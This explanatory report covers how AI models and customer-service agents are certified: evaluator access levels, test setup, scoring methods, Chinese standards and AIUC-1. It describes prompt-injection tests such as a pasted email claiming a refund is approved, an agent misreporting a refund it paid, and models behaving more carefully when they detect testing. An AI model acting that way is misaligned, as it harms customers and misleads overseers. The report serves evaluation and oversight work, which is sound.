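Companies can reuse much of this material for other assessments. Before an AI audit, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, asks for many of the same things, including security policies, change logs, data-flow diagrams and reports from earlier audits. The ICO's audits don't lead to a certificate.

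### Access to the model

Evaluators describe access by how much of the system they can see. With black-box access, they can send inputs and read outputs, as a customer would. This is enough to measure how often a customer-service agent misstates the refund policy or obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a message, but not to show why it does so. If an attack fails, evaluators can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the message. If a filter blocked it, a reworded attack might get through.

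Black-box tests can also miss rare failures. If an agent makes a dangerous mistake in one conversation out of 10,000, 5,000 independent and representative tests have only a 39% chance of showing it at least once. Attacks aimed at known weaknesses improve the odds, but the tester needs some idea of what those weaknesses are.

Gray-box access adds some internal information, such as the system prompt, the filter settings, the code that connects the agent to its tools, or the log of each action. Testers can then write attacks against the agent's actual instructions and compare what the agent did with what it told the customer. For example, an agent might say it refused a refund when the log shows it paid one. Without the log, a black-box tester would record that conversation as a success.

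AIUC-1's two assessors have gray-box access only in combination, because AIUC sends the adversarial prompts while the audit firm reads the code and logs. The tests benefit from what the firm learns only if it shares that with AIUC, so a developer could ask how the two share information.

White-box access covers everything, including the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Evaluators can examine activity inside the model and use the weights to calculate attacks directly. They can also retrain a copy to see whether a dangerous ability is gone or the model has only learned to refuse. This is the best way to look for hidden problems, but it requires rare skills and exposes the developer's most valuable asset to theft. Many agent developers cannot provide this access because they rent a model from a supplier and never hold its weights. Developers of frontier models negotiate their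 own access terms with outside testers.

Even black-box testing requires some preparation. 數位發展部數位產業署's *人工智慧(AI)產品與系統評測參考指引(草案)* (2024), a draft testing guide from Taiwan's digital industries agency, requires a standardised API, the connection through which the testing software sends its questions. The developer also supplies the model's settings, so that the tested system matches the product. For a language model, these include the maximum length of an answer, penalties that discourage repetition, and temperature, which controls how random the wording is. If the temperature is wrong, the tested system could behave noticeably more or less erratically than the product on sale.

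### Setting up the test

Testers need a copy of the product in which a successful attack does no harm. For the refund agent, this would mean invented customers, test accounts and a payment system that doesn't move money. The copy should otherwise match the real product closely, including its filters and permissions. If the developer leaves out the agent's tools, testers can't check whether an attacker could misuse them.

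Rate limits, which cap the number of requests a user can send in a given time, are easy to overlook. ElevenLabs' certification involved more than 5,000 simulations. If each simulation required ten requests, testers would need about 14 hours to send 50,000 requests at 60 a minute, but a week at five a minute. Low limits can distort results as well as delay them. The sample code in the Taiwanese guide treats a failed request as an empty answer, so unless testers separate the two, they could mark the model down for a connection fault.

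The developer should also freeze the version under test, including the model, system prompt, tools, filters and any documents the agent consults. If the developer rents its model, it should request a fixed version, because the supplier might otherwise update the model during the evaluation. The results would then cover two different systems, and the scope on the certificate might match neither.

Freezing the product is harder when the evaluator tests a live version, as Schellman says AIUC does. The company may be reluctant to leave a known security hole open during testing. It can keep a frozen copy for the evaluator while it updates the live product, but then it has to record the differences and assess whether they matter. Alternatively, the evaluator can repeat the affected tests after the update.

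Before the developer shares any of this material, the parties normally sign a confidentiality agreement. It should specify who can see the material, where they can keep it, when they must delete it and what the evaluator may publish. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), a standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, includes requirements on confidentiality and on exchanging information with clients. The agreement should still let the evaluator disclose which requests the developer refused, because a report that omits this can make a limited test look thorough.

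### People who can answer questions

The developer must also make staff available to explain the documents and access it provides. Auditors interview the staff who run a process and compare their answers with the written policy and the logs. If an engineer describes a different approval process from the one in the policy, the auditor needs to find out which one is actually used. Testers also need a technical contact who can restore a broken connection or explain an unexpected error.

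Schellman advises companies to have clear documentation of each use of AI, a defined owner for each deployment and a working process for monitoring it in place beforehand. The owner matters most for interviews, because a compliance manager may know the policy well without knowing how the agent works. Annex VII also requires developers to give the notified body access to the premises where they design, develop and test their systems.

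Published data on why evaluators send files back is hard to find, so the table lists the defects that are likely given the requirements.

| Stage | What the developer supplies | In what form | Common defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Company details, list of AI systems, declaration about other applications | Application form and signed statement | The list omits a system that shares the quality system |
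| Technical documentation | Design, test results, risk management and monitoring plan | Annex IV file, or the simplified form for smaller companies | Test reports lack a date or signature, or describe an older version |
| Training data | Sources, licences and selection methods; the datasets if requested | Datasheets, contracts, written submission or remote access | No records for a bought-in model or for synthetic data |
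| Evidence of practice | Policies, contracts, code, configuration and logs | Documents, screenshots, log samples or direct review | The logs don't show a control that the policy describes |
| Testing | Access to the system, its settings and its tools | API, test accounts and a frozen version | Rate limits are too low, or the model changes during the test |
| Interviews and support | Engineers, system owners and a technical contact | Calls, meetings and site visits | The only person available knows the policy but not the system |

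## How the tests are run and scored

The evaluator can start a test run once it has the developer's documents and access to the system. It connects to the model, tries a few questions, selects the test items and collects the answers. Software scores most of the answers, and people check a sample. The evaluator then repeats any items that failed for technical reasons and writes the report. A machine can get through several thousand questions in a working day, so the length of a run depends mostly on how many answers people have to read.

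### A medical test centre in Beijing

The evaluation centre at Beijing's national base for medical AI tests medical models and the products built on them. It outlines its methods in a short document, *医疗人工智能应用评测体系简介*. The developer applies and supplies an interface to its model. The centre's platform automatically matches the model to suitable tasks, runs them on a shared dataset and generates a report. Experts re-check the results.

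The centre has designed more than 70 tasks in six areas, ranging from medical ethics to treatment decisions within a specialty. When it published the description, only thoracic surgery was open for testing. That part covers more than ten diseases and 40 subtypes, and includes over 20 tasks, such as identifying the cause of a disease, telling similar diseases apart and reasoning from scans.

The base also helps bring medical AI to market. In January 2026 its operating company and Beijing Tongren Hospital agreed to build an ophthalmology dataset and promote AI products for eye care, according to the Beijing Municipal Health Commission's *From Laying a Solid Foundation to Empowerment and Efficiency Enhancement* (2026). If the centre opens an eye-care test, a developer of a competing product might want to ask who wrote the questions and who can see its answers.

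A sister base in Zhejiang runs a larger programme with CAICT and Peking Union Medical College. Nearly 300 senior hospital specialists from 64 clinical fields helped build its 22 test sets, and by August 2026 it had tested 67 models, according to Zhejiang Daily's *从实验室到诊室，医学AI要过几道关* (2026). This base also supplies its own medical model to hospitals and companies, which raises the same question about independence.

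### Connecting the model and making a trial run

China's national standard for testing large models is GB/T 45288.2-2025, *人工智能 大模型 第2部分* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025). If the model has an API, the evaluator writes a program that sends questions in batches and stores the answers. Otherwise, testers use the website or app as a customer would, which is far slower. At two minutes a question, one person would need about 33 hours to enter 1,000 questions.

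Connecting can take the developer little time. Limebear reports in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, an article for ElevenLabs, that the Italian property site Immobiliare.it spent less than two hours of engineering time configuring the AIUC-1 tests of its voice agent. ElevenLabs sells the platform that the agent runs on, so this is a vendor's figure for a favourable case. A company that has to build test accounts and a dummy payment system would probably need longer.

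Before the full run, the evaluator can send the model perhaps 50 questions and read every answer. Problems are easiest to catch at this stage, such as answers that are cut off, images that arrive blank, or a scoring program that can't extract the final diagnosis from a long reply.

The evaluator can also test the questions. *医疗大模型应用测试方法*, a test method for medical models from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association (2025), suggests running a baseline model on a new dataset to check how hard the dataset is and whether it separates strong models from weak ones. If the baseline model gets 99% right, the questions are too easy to rank better models. If it gets 2% right, the questions may be very hard, or the answer key may be wrong.

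### Selecting the items

GB/T 45288.2 assigns tasks by type of model. A text-only model gets 12 basic tasks, including summarising, translating and answering questions, and five advanced ones, including mathematics and writing code. The model has to pass the basic tasks before it takes the advanced ones. The standard contains no pass mark, so each evaluator has to choose one, and two evaluators could disagree about which models pass.

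The standard requires at least 200 test items for each ability, and the evaluator runs the whole test three times and averages the results. If each of the 17 text tasks counts as one ability, the test needs at least 3,400 items, which produce 10,200 answers over the three runs. The number would be higher if each skill within a task counts as an ability, because most tasks cover several. Text classification, for example, lists five skills, including sentiment analysis and splitting sentences into words, so it would need at least 1,000 items.

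The Shanghai method also requires about 200 items in each dataset, but it requires three runs only for questions that call for judgement, and one run for questions with a fixed answer. This saves machine time but makes the results somewhat less reliable, since a language model can answer the same multiple-choice question differently on different days.

### Scoring by software

Software can mark an answer reliably when the correct one is fixed. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. GB/T 45288.2 notes that accuracy is unreliable when some kinds of case are much more common than others. Suppose 10 out of 100 chest scans show a tumour. A model that labels every scan healthy is 90% accurate but finds none of the tumours.

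Evaluators therefore add two measures. Recall is the share of real tumours that the model finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. If a second model raises 12 alarms and 8 are right, its recall is 80% and its precision is 67%. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score here is 73%, although the model's accuracy is 94%. The Beijing centre uses a version called micro-F1. For a surgeon, separate precision and recall figures are more useful than F1, which weights them equally, because a missed tumour usually does more harm than a false alarm.

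Free-text answers are harder to mark. The Beijing centre also uses BLEU and ROUGE-L, which compare the wording of an answer with a reference answer. ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. If the reference is "The scan shows no signs of a tumour" and the answer is "The scan shows clear signs of a tumour", seven of the eight words match, so the answer scores 0.875 out of 1 even though it means the opposite. These measures are quick and repeatable, but a high score is poor evidence that medical advice is correct.

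### Scoring by a judge model

A judge model is a language model that scores another model's answers, using the question, the marking rules and often a reference answer. The Beijing centre uses one to assess how a model reasons through different clinical situations, which word matching can't do. It then checks whether machine and human scores agree.

GB/T 45288.2 allows evaluators to use judge models if they choose a judge suited to the task, write clear scoring rules into its instructions and have people review the judge's work. Evaluators may also use several judges and compare them.

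A test by Beijing Friendship Hospital and its partners supports the use of human review. They gave five general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, real, anonymised cases from seven hospital departments. More than 400 doctors scored the answers without knowing which model had written them. An AI judge also scored the answers and chose a different winner from the doctors, according to Beijing Daily's *AI不够“当医生”但能“帮医生”* (2026).

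Li Jian, a radiologist on the team, blamed the AI judge's reliance on a standard answer. Different specialists can respond to chest pain in different ways and all be right. A cardiologist first looks for coronary disease, a lung specialist thinks of a blood clot in the lung, and an emergency doctor orders an electrocardiogram at once.

The five models were already old when the newspaper reported the results in July 2026, so the ranking has little value today. A newer judge might also agree with doctors more often. But the doctors disagreed among themselves, with differences between senior and junior doctors and between regions. An evaluator that adjusts its judge to match four senior surgeons from one hospital will get a judge that reproduces those surgeons' marking habits. The evaluator should therefore report who the human markers were and how closely the judge matched them.

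### Scoring by people

Under GB/T 45288.2, people rate answers from 1 to 5, first overall and then on eight points: relevance, completeness, usefulness, coherence, consistency, following instructions, truthfulness and harmfulness. An overall 4 means that most of the answer is correct and the errors are minor, but an overall 3 means that most of it is wrong or untrue, with some errors on key points. A model that averages 3.2 overall therefore typically gives bad answers, even though its score is above the midpoint of the scale.

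Markers need training and written rules, and the evaluator has to check that they agree. The Shanghai method requires a kappa of at least 0.8. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two doctors each pass 80% of the answers and agree on 90% of them. By chance alone they would agree on 68%, so kappa is only 0.69. They would have to agree on about 94% to reach 0.8. If markers fall short of 0.8, the method's remedies include clearer rules, more training and more experts, all of which take time.

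People usually check only a sample of the judge model's scores. A random sample shows how often the judge is wrong, and the evaluator can also check the answers on which several judges disagreed. If doctors re-mark 200 random answers and reject the judge's verdict on 10, the judge's error rate is about 5%. If all 10 were bad answers that the judge had passed, the published pass rate is probably about five points too high, and the evaluator should correct it or have people mark more answers.

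### Repeating faulty items and writing the report

Some items fail for reasons unrelated to the model's ability, such as a dropped connection, an unreadable image or a mistake in the answer key. The evaluator can fix a connection or image fault and rerun the item. If the answer key is wrong, the evaluator should correct or remove the item for every model it has tested, not only the one whose developer complained.

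The evaluator must set the rule for repeating items before anyone sees the scores. If a model has an 85% chance of passing each item, independently each time, repeating every failed item once and keeping the better result would raise its score to almost 98%. The evaluator should therefore log the first answer, the reason for the repeat and the second answer.

A useful report includes the model version and settings, the number of items in each task, the scoring method, how closely the markers agreed, and how many items the evaluator repeated or removed. Results for each task matter more than one total. For example, a medical model that scored 95% on textbook knowledge and 60% on reading scans would average about 78%, which doesn't reflect its performance on either task.

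### Thresholds in China's safety standard

A second Chinese standard, GB/T 45654-2025, covers the safety of generative AI services and has been in force since November 2025. Unlike GB/T 45288.2, it has pass marks. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) gives these minimum sizes and results for tests of a model's output:

| What the test checks | Question bank | Sample | Result needed |
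|---|---|---|---|
| Safe content, marked by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% safe |
| Safe content, marked by software | Same bank | 1,000 | At least 90% safe |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

An answer counts as safe if it contains none of 31 listed risks. These include discrimination, privacy violations, disclosure of other people's trade secrets, and political content such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system. A score of "95% safe" under this standard is therefore partly a measure of political compliance.

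The test in the last row stops a model from passing by refusing everything. Such a model would produce no unsafe content and would refuse every question it should, but it would fail badly on the questions it should answer. The bank of questions it should answer must include some about China's political system, history and culture, so a developer can't just block those subjects.

The 2,000-question bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the evaluator can choose which risks the other 870 questions cover. The same model could score differently depending on whether most of those 870 are about copyright or terrorism.

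The standard is mainly for public services that can shape opinion or mobilise people, and it supports their filing and registration with the state. Meeting it does not earn the developer a paid certificate, but third-party evaluators may use it as a reference, so its sample sizes and thresholds could appear in a commercial report.

### Adversarial testing for AIUC-1

The Chinese standards rely mostly on prepared questions. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, defines adversarial testing as structured attempts to get around a model's safeguards and elicit harmful behaviour, using techniques that real attackers might use. An attacker who fails once can rephrase the request, split it into harmless-looking parts or hide it in a document that an AI agent will read.

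AIUC runs these tests for AIUC-1 on the live product, after the company has fixed the gaps from the first assessment. According to Limebear, the tests cover invented information, hidden instructions, data leaks, unsafe tool use and harmful output. They depend on what the agent does, so a voice agent faces attacks that a coding agent does not. ElevenLabs says AIUC bases its scenarios on documented failures of real AI systems.

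To test a refund agent, for example, AIUC could send a message from a "customer" with a pasted email containing the line "the manager has approved a full refund". The agent passes if it checks the order and the refund rules, and fails if it pays without checking. The tester could then try the same trick in another language, with a forged reference number, or after ten friendly messages.

ElevenLabs published one of the few figures for the size of such a test. Its voice agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. The company presents this as confirmation that the agents are robust, but neither its announcement nor Limebear's article gives a pass rate, so the figure indicates only how extensively AIUC tested them. AIUC-1 does produce pass and fail rates for each category, which a customer can request from ElevenLabs.

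An even split would put about 417 tests in each category. If the agents had passed all 417 in one category, their true failure rate on similar attacks could still be as high as 0.7%, at the 95% confidence level. A buyer can use the failure rate under attack to compare two agents, provided both faced the same attacks. It doesn't translate directly into a failure rate in daily use, because most callers are not attackers.

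### How long a run takes

The evaluator can estimate machine time with simple arithmetic:

machine time = items × repeats × seconds per answer ÷ parallel requests

With 5,000 items, three repeats, 20 seconds per answer and 10 requests at a time, the run takes 30,000 seconds, or 8.3 hours. Time spent by people follows a similar formula:

human time = answers × graders per answer × minutes per answer

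If two graders each spend five minutes on each of 1,000 answers, grading takes about 167 hours. A team of four, each grading for six hours a day, would finish in about seven working days. These figures are illustrations and do not come from any evaluator's price list or schedule.

| Job | Assumptions | Working time | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate 15,000 answers | 20 seconds each, 10 at a time | 8.3 machine hours | One working day |
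| Generate 15,000 answers | 20 seconds each, one at a time | 83 machine hours | 3.5 days, running day and night |
| Run 5,835 voice conversations | 3 minutes each, 10 at a time | 29 machine hours | A little over a day |
| Mark 1,000 answers by hand | 2 graders, 5 minutes each | 167 hours | 7 working days for four people |
| Mark all 15,000 answers by hand | 2 graders, 5 minutes each | 2,500 hours | 104 working days for four people |
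| Mark the Chinese safety samples by hand | 1,600 answers, 1 grader, 2 minutes each | 53 hours | 2.2 working days for four people |

The fifth row shows why evaluators use judge models despite their faults. Few developers would wait five months for two doctors to read every answer, or want to pay for it. The evaluator can also save time by using only one grader for easy items, but then it can't measure agreement between graders on those items.

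When people do the marking, speeding up the machine run barely shortens the total time. Raising the number of parallel requests from 10 to 40 would cut the machine run from 8.3 hours to about two, but the marking would still take seven days. The formulas leave out the trial run, training for the markers, arguments about difficult answers and repeats. If the markers' agreement is too low and they have to mark the sample again, marking takes fourteen days.

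### How exact a score is

A test uses a sample of all the questions that users might ask, so another sample would give a slightly different score. For a pass rate p on n independent items, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

A 90% pass rate on 1,000 items has a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 88.1% and 91.9%.

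| Items | Margin at a 90% pass rate |
|---|---|
| 200 | 4.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1.9 points |
| 4,000 | 0.9 points |

The evaluator needs four times as many items to halve the margin of error. With 200 items, the minimum in GB/T 45288.2, a model that scores 91% on a task is not clearly better than one that scores 88%, because the difference could be due to chance.

The margin matters most near a threshold. With the safety standard's 90% pass mark and a sample of 1,000, a model with a true rate of 89% would pass about one time in six, and one with a true rate of 91% would fail about one time in eight. A developer whose own tests show 91% has good reason to improve the model before paying for an outside test.

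Asking the same 1,000 questions three times evens out the randomness in the model's answers, but it doesn't produce 3,000 independent items. If the questions happen to be easy, repeating them doesn't correct for that. Similarly, 1,000 items made by changing the names and dates in 100 originals provide less information about the model than 1,000 separate questions.

The formula accounts only for random sampling error. It omits the effects of a lenient judge, a wrong answer key or a test that measures the wrong thing, any of which can change a score by more than two points.

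### What can invalidate a run

If test questions were in the model's training data, a high score may reflect memory instead of skill. The Beijing centre draws on textbooks and guidelines, which many models have probably read, and on patient records and scans, which they are less likely to have seen. The Chinese safety standard requires evaluators to update the question banks at least once a month, which limits the damage if questions leak.

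The evaluator can check whether a model has already seen the test questions by writing new ones of the same difficulty and comparing the scores. Suppose a model scores 92% on 200 old questions and 78% on 200 new ones. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about seven points, so the evaluator should suspect a leak or check whether the new questions are harder than intended. Testing a model that can't have seen either set would help show which explanation is right.

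GB/T 45288.2 tells evaluators to set up the test environment according to the product's manual. A small error in the settings can change the result. For example, if a length limit cuts off 30 of 1,000 answers before the final diagnosis, the scoring program marks all 30 as wrong, and a model that should have scored 91% could score 88%.

Evaluators should count refusals separately from wrong answers, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. For example, a medical model may decline to name a disease and tell the patient to see a doctor. If the software counts this as a wrong answer, the score may understate the model's knowledge. The mistake is more serious in a test for dangerous abilities. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still be able to do so, and an attacker who gets around the refusal could obtain the instructions. Where evaluators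 need to measure knowledge, they should ask the developer for a version without the safeguards.

If a model detects that it is being tested, it may behave more carefully than it would with real users, and its score will then overstate its safety. Test questions often look artificial. For example, the customer is called John Smith, the company has no history and every message contains a trap. AIUC tests the live product, which removes some of these clues, but thousands of attacks in a few days still don't look much like ordinary customer use.

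Recognition is harder to detect than the other three problems because the scores alone don't reveal it. If the developer provides access to the model's written reasoning, the evaluator can search it for remarks about being tested. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so finding no such remarks is only weak evidence that it didn't recognise the test. The evaluator can also rewrite a sample of the items using details from real conversations and compare the results. If the agent refuses 98% of the improper refunds in the artificial version and 90% in the realistic one, the lower figure is the better guide to how it will perform with customers.

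## Expert review, the decision and publication

Once testing ends, qualified people review the results and decide what to do with them. People who read a certificate see almost nothing of this stage. Money can also do the most damage here, because a certification body that hopes for the developer's business next year has a reason to interpret a doubtful result in the developer's favor.

### What reviewers check

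ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, requires the evaluator to document all its results before the review begins. At least one reviewer must then go through all the information and results, according to the *ISO/IEC 17065 Sample Checklist* (2021) from IAS, an accreditation body. For a customer-service agent, the file would probably contain the agreed scope, the test plan, the logs and scores, the auditor's notes on policies and code, and any nonconformities.

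A good first step for reviewers is to compare the scope with the logs. If the scope names the September version of the agent but the logs come from the July version, the scores may be accurate, but they apply to a different product.

Test validity takes more judgement. Suppose the scheme requires the agent to resist manipulation, and testers sent it 2,000 hostile messages, each in a new conversation. A real fraudster might build up to a fraudulent request over 20 messages. The score is informative about single-message attacks but provides little evidence about longer ones, so the reviewer should ask for tests with longer conversations or narrow the claim on the certificate.

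Gaps in the evidence are easier to miss, because a thick file can hide them. The auditor may have a refund policy and a screenshot of the approval limit, but no log entry showing that the limit stopped a refund. A reviewer who accepts this is taking the company's word that the control works. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* warns that documentation alone can satisfy some of AIUC-1's safety and society controls. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), by Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, disagrees about safety, saying that a company can't pass that part without adversarial tests. A buyer can find out which is right for a particular agent by looking in the audit report for test results under those headings.

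A reviewer trying to be fair can most easily do harm when a score is borderline. Suppose the pass mark is 90% and the model gets 892 of 1,000 items right. The developer asks for another 1,000 items, and the model gets 906 right. The model passes if the second run replaces the first, but fails if the reviewer pools the two, because 1,798 out of 2,000 is 89.9%. Pooling is the better rule, since a borderline model that is retested on enough fresh samples will eventually pass by luck.

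The reviewer also has to judge whether the testers did enough. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a November 2025 interview on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist said that when to stop testing is a judgement call, guided by how much assurance the market wants and will pay for. Security testers have long worked this way, but it leaves the reviewer with no fixed standard to cite when a client is in a hurry.

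### What they can decide

The simplest decision is pass or fail. Some schemes award a grade instead, which gives buyers more information but creates several borderlines rather than one. If the evidence is too thin to decide, the reviewer can send the file back for more tests.

Under ISO/IEC 17065, the certification body must tell the developer about every nonconformity. If the developer wants to continue, the body explains what extra evaluation it would need to confirm the repairs, then repeats that part of the process. If the body refuses certification, it must give the developer its reasons. The developer can also appeal. Nobody who took part in the original work, or who was the developer's employee or consultant within the previous two years, may decide the appeal.

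The standard allows a body to issue a certificate only after the developer has fulfilled the requirements, so the body cannot grant a conditional pass that leaves a problem to be fixed by a later date. It can, however, restrict how the system is used. For example, it could certify the refund agent for order enquiries only, with refunds switched off, as long as the scope on the certificate states this clearly.

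### Keeping testers out of the decision

ISO/IEC 17065 bars anyone who took part in the evaluation from reviewing it or making the certification decision. One person may do both the review and the decision. The decision-maker must work for the certification body or for an organisation under its control, so a body can hire an outside laboratory to run the tests but can't let the laboratory make the decision.

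Someone other than the tester makes the decision, mostly for psychological reasons. A tester who spent three weeks building a set of attacks will find it hard to notice that they were the wrong ones, and may have come to like the developer's engineers. *Trust but verify*, an International Code Council article on management-system certification, calls the decision the "last firewall" because it is the only point at which anyone besides the auditor can make a technical judgement.

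The rule raises the question of whether a supervisor who sat in on an audit can review it afterwards. European Accreditation, the European association of accreditation bodies, answered in *Question 37.6 Independency of reviewer* (2019) that an observer normally isn't involved in the evaluation, but that the person's exact role has to be clear. A supervisor who suggested which logs to sample would presumably count as involved and so couldn't review the audit.

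Even when different people do the testing and make the decision, they may share an employer that loses a client whenever it refuses a certificate. ISO/IEC 17065 therefore requires a mechanism, usually a committee, in which no single interest predominates. The committee may go to the authorities or the accreditation body if management ignores its advice. A2LA, an American accreditation body, gives the example of a certifier that charges an "expedite fee" for a faster decision. The committee could find that such a fee endangers impartiality.

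The standard also bars a certification body from helping to design or implement a product that it certifies, and from suggesting that certification would be easier or cheaper with a particular consultant.

### Three arrangements

| | CAICT | Notified body under the EU AI Act | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the evidence | CAICT tests the model | The developer, with checks and further tests by the notified body | AIUC tests the agent; an audit firm gathers the other evidence |
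| Who decides | CAICT | The notified body | AIUC |
| Possible result | A level or risk grade | A certificate, sometimes with conditions, or a reasoned refusal | A certificate for one year |

In January 2025, CAICT launched an evaluation of multimodal models, which handle images, audio or video as well as text. The developer SenseTime announced in *A First in China* that its SenseNova Unified Large Model had received Level 4+, the highest rating, and was the first model in China to do so. The announcement doesn't date the result, but it mentions a product launch in April, so it came out in April 2025 or later, at least three months after the evaluation opened.

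More than 60 organisations wrote the standard behind the test, which has over 30 capability indicators in four modules: core capabilities, comprehension, generation and specialised testing. The result is a single level, so a buyer who needs a model to read X-ray images can't tell from "4+" how well SenseNova did on images as opposed to audio, and SenseTime doesn't give the scores. SenseTime is also vague about which version earned the level. It names the Unified Large Model, launched in January, but illustrates the achievement with features of SenseNova V6, launched in April.

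Level 4+ is a capability grade, so higher is better, but CAICT also issues safety evaluations, where a higher grade means more risk. A customer who sees only "CAICT certificate" on a slide needs to ask whether it grades capability or risk.

A notified body has less freedom, since it can only certify the system or refuse. The certificate must identify the system and state the examination's conclusions and any conditions for the certificate's validity. Notified bodies must also tell each other about certificates they refuse, which makes it harder for a rejected developer to apply to another body without the refusal being known. The developer can appeal the body's decision.

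Under AIUC-1, AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate, while an outside audit firm collects evidence, writes the report and gives guidance on certification, according to Schellman (2026), the first such firm. ISO/IEC 17065 requires different people to do the testing and make the certification decision. AIUC does both, but it could still satisfy this rule by assigning them to different staff. Schellman does not say in its announcement whether AIUC does this, so a buyer could reasonably ask.

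### What becomes public

ISO/IEC 17065 requires a certification body to keep a record of each certified product, the standard it met and the client's name, but each scheme determines how much of this is published. At a minimum, the body must confirm on request whether a certificate is valid. It must also make available its rules for granting and refusing certificates, a description of how it is funded and general information about its fees.

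These rules do not require the certifier to publish refusals. A directory of 40 certified agents may therefore represent 41 applicants or 400, and a certificate would mean much less if there were only 41.

CAICT publishes more about its safety tests, but usually without naming the models. The 15 models it graded in July 2025 included nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek, according to ChinAI, which describes the tests as assessments of coding models. Nine of the 15 were graded medium risk and two high risk. At least five of those eleven must have been Alibaba's, because only six of the 15 came from other companies.

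Most of CAICT's other results are anonymous. ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, a 2025 review of three Chinese safety benchmarks, found that CAICT published the most regularly of the three, with new results every quarter, but didn't publicly attribute scores to companies. For the last quarter of 2024, it tested nine multimodal models and seven language models against attacks such as hidden instructions. Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI, also thought the tests had narrowed to little more than hallucination. He later withdrew that criticism because he had missed the detailed coding tests, but the complaint about anonymity still applies.

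An anonymous finding is hard to act on. In its November 2025 report, CAICT described a Chinese reasoning model whose rate of harmful output under attack had risen by 200%. A company that uses a Chinese reasoning model would need to know whether its model is the one described. It would also need the starting rate, since a 200% rise could be from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

There is a case for CAICT keeping results anonymous, because it relies on an industry alliance to recruit companies, and fewer might volunteer if a bad result could appear under their name. Anonymous results can still warn the whole industry about a common weakness. But they put no pressure on developers that did badly, and they let developers that did well advertise their grades while the rest stay silent. The results promised from the 2026 round will be more useful to buyers if they name the developers.

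In Europe, developers of most stand-alone high-risk systems must register them in an EU database, with a copy of any certificate from a notified body. Systems for police, immigration and border control go into a section that the public can't see, although the people affected by these systems have the least choice.

An AIUC-1 certificate can appear in a public registry. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* describes Alpharun's sales-coaching product and what AIUC-1 verifies. The audit report is a much better basis for a purchase than the listing. Kvist describes this report as the audit's main output, covering each safeguard and each set of test results and leaving the final "go or no-go" to the customer.

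### The dispute over AIUC

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance that the certificates make possible. In his article on AIUC-1, Lenny Zeltser calls this incentive chain the most consequential question about the scheme and cites security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that it creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC earns money when it certifies a developer and may earn more when the developer buys a policy, so it can lose both sources of income if it refuses a certificate.

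Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit ratings. Bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Audit firms face a milder version of the same problem because developers pick their auditors and the firms compete for repeat business. The number of auditors is also growing, which gives developers more chances to find a lenient one. Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation for AIUC-1 on 4 November.

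AIUC's founders answered the credit-rating objection in their Cognitive Revolution interview. Kvist argued that insurance gives AIUC "skin in the game". Moody's, he said, had no direct financial stake beyond trust in its name, so nothing forced it to bear the risk it was creating. His co-founder Rajiv Dattani explained the mechanism. AIUC plans to act as a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers. The insurers pay AIUC according to the profit on those policies, so after large losses it would earn much less or nothing. Kvist added that insurers would then stop working with AIUC, and it would go out of business. (The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, disclosed that he had invested in the company.)

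The reply is partly persuasive, because few certification bodies lose money when a certified product fails. But AIUC bears less of the loss than the phrase "skin in the game" suggests. Mindgard points out that a licensed insurer pays the claims, and names Beazley as one partner. AIUC itself risks only its commission, and it risks nothing when a certified developer doesn't buy a policy.

A rough calculation shows how much these details matter. Lenient certification costs AIUC more than it brings in only if the loss from a claim exceeds this amount:

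break-even loss = certification fee ÷ (chance the developer is insured × extra chance of a claim)

If the fee is $50,000, half of certified developers buy insurance, and certifying a weak agent adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a large claim, AIUC would have to lose $1 million per claim for leniency to become unprofitable. If every developer were insured and the added chance were 20 points, the threshold would fall to $250,000. These numbers are invented, except for the fee, which falls within the five-to-six-figure range the founders confirmed. A lost commission on one policy would probably be too small to reach either threshold, but losing an insurer's whole business could easily exceed both. The incentive to be strict should therefore work best against failures that would embarrass AIUC's partners, and less well against routine carelessness.

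Insurance also covers only some harms. If an agent treats loan applicants unfairly and none of them sues, the insurer pays nothing and AIUC's commission is unaffected.

Kvist's favourite precedent is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark appears on electrical goods. Insurers funded UL after electric wiring began to burn houses down. The example supports the idea that insurers make good sponsors of testing, but it differs from AIUC-1 on the disputed question of who pays, because developers pay for AIUC-1 certification.

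The critics could give more weight to AIUC's help in closing gaps before certification, which the Cloud Security Alliance also describes. Dattani said that AIUC had worked hands-on with its smallest customer, a firm of two or three people, to implement the security measures the standard requires. A start-up may well need that help, but ISO/IEC 17065 bars a certification body from certifying a product it helped implement. No external accreditation body holds AIUC to that rule.

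AIUC takes outside advice on the standard itself from security leaders at large companies, academic researchers and firms that build safeguards. It also consults the companies it certifies, which know what works in practice and have an interest in requirements they can already meet.

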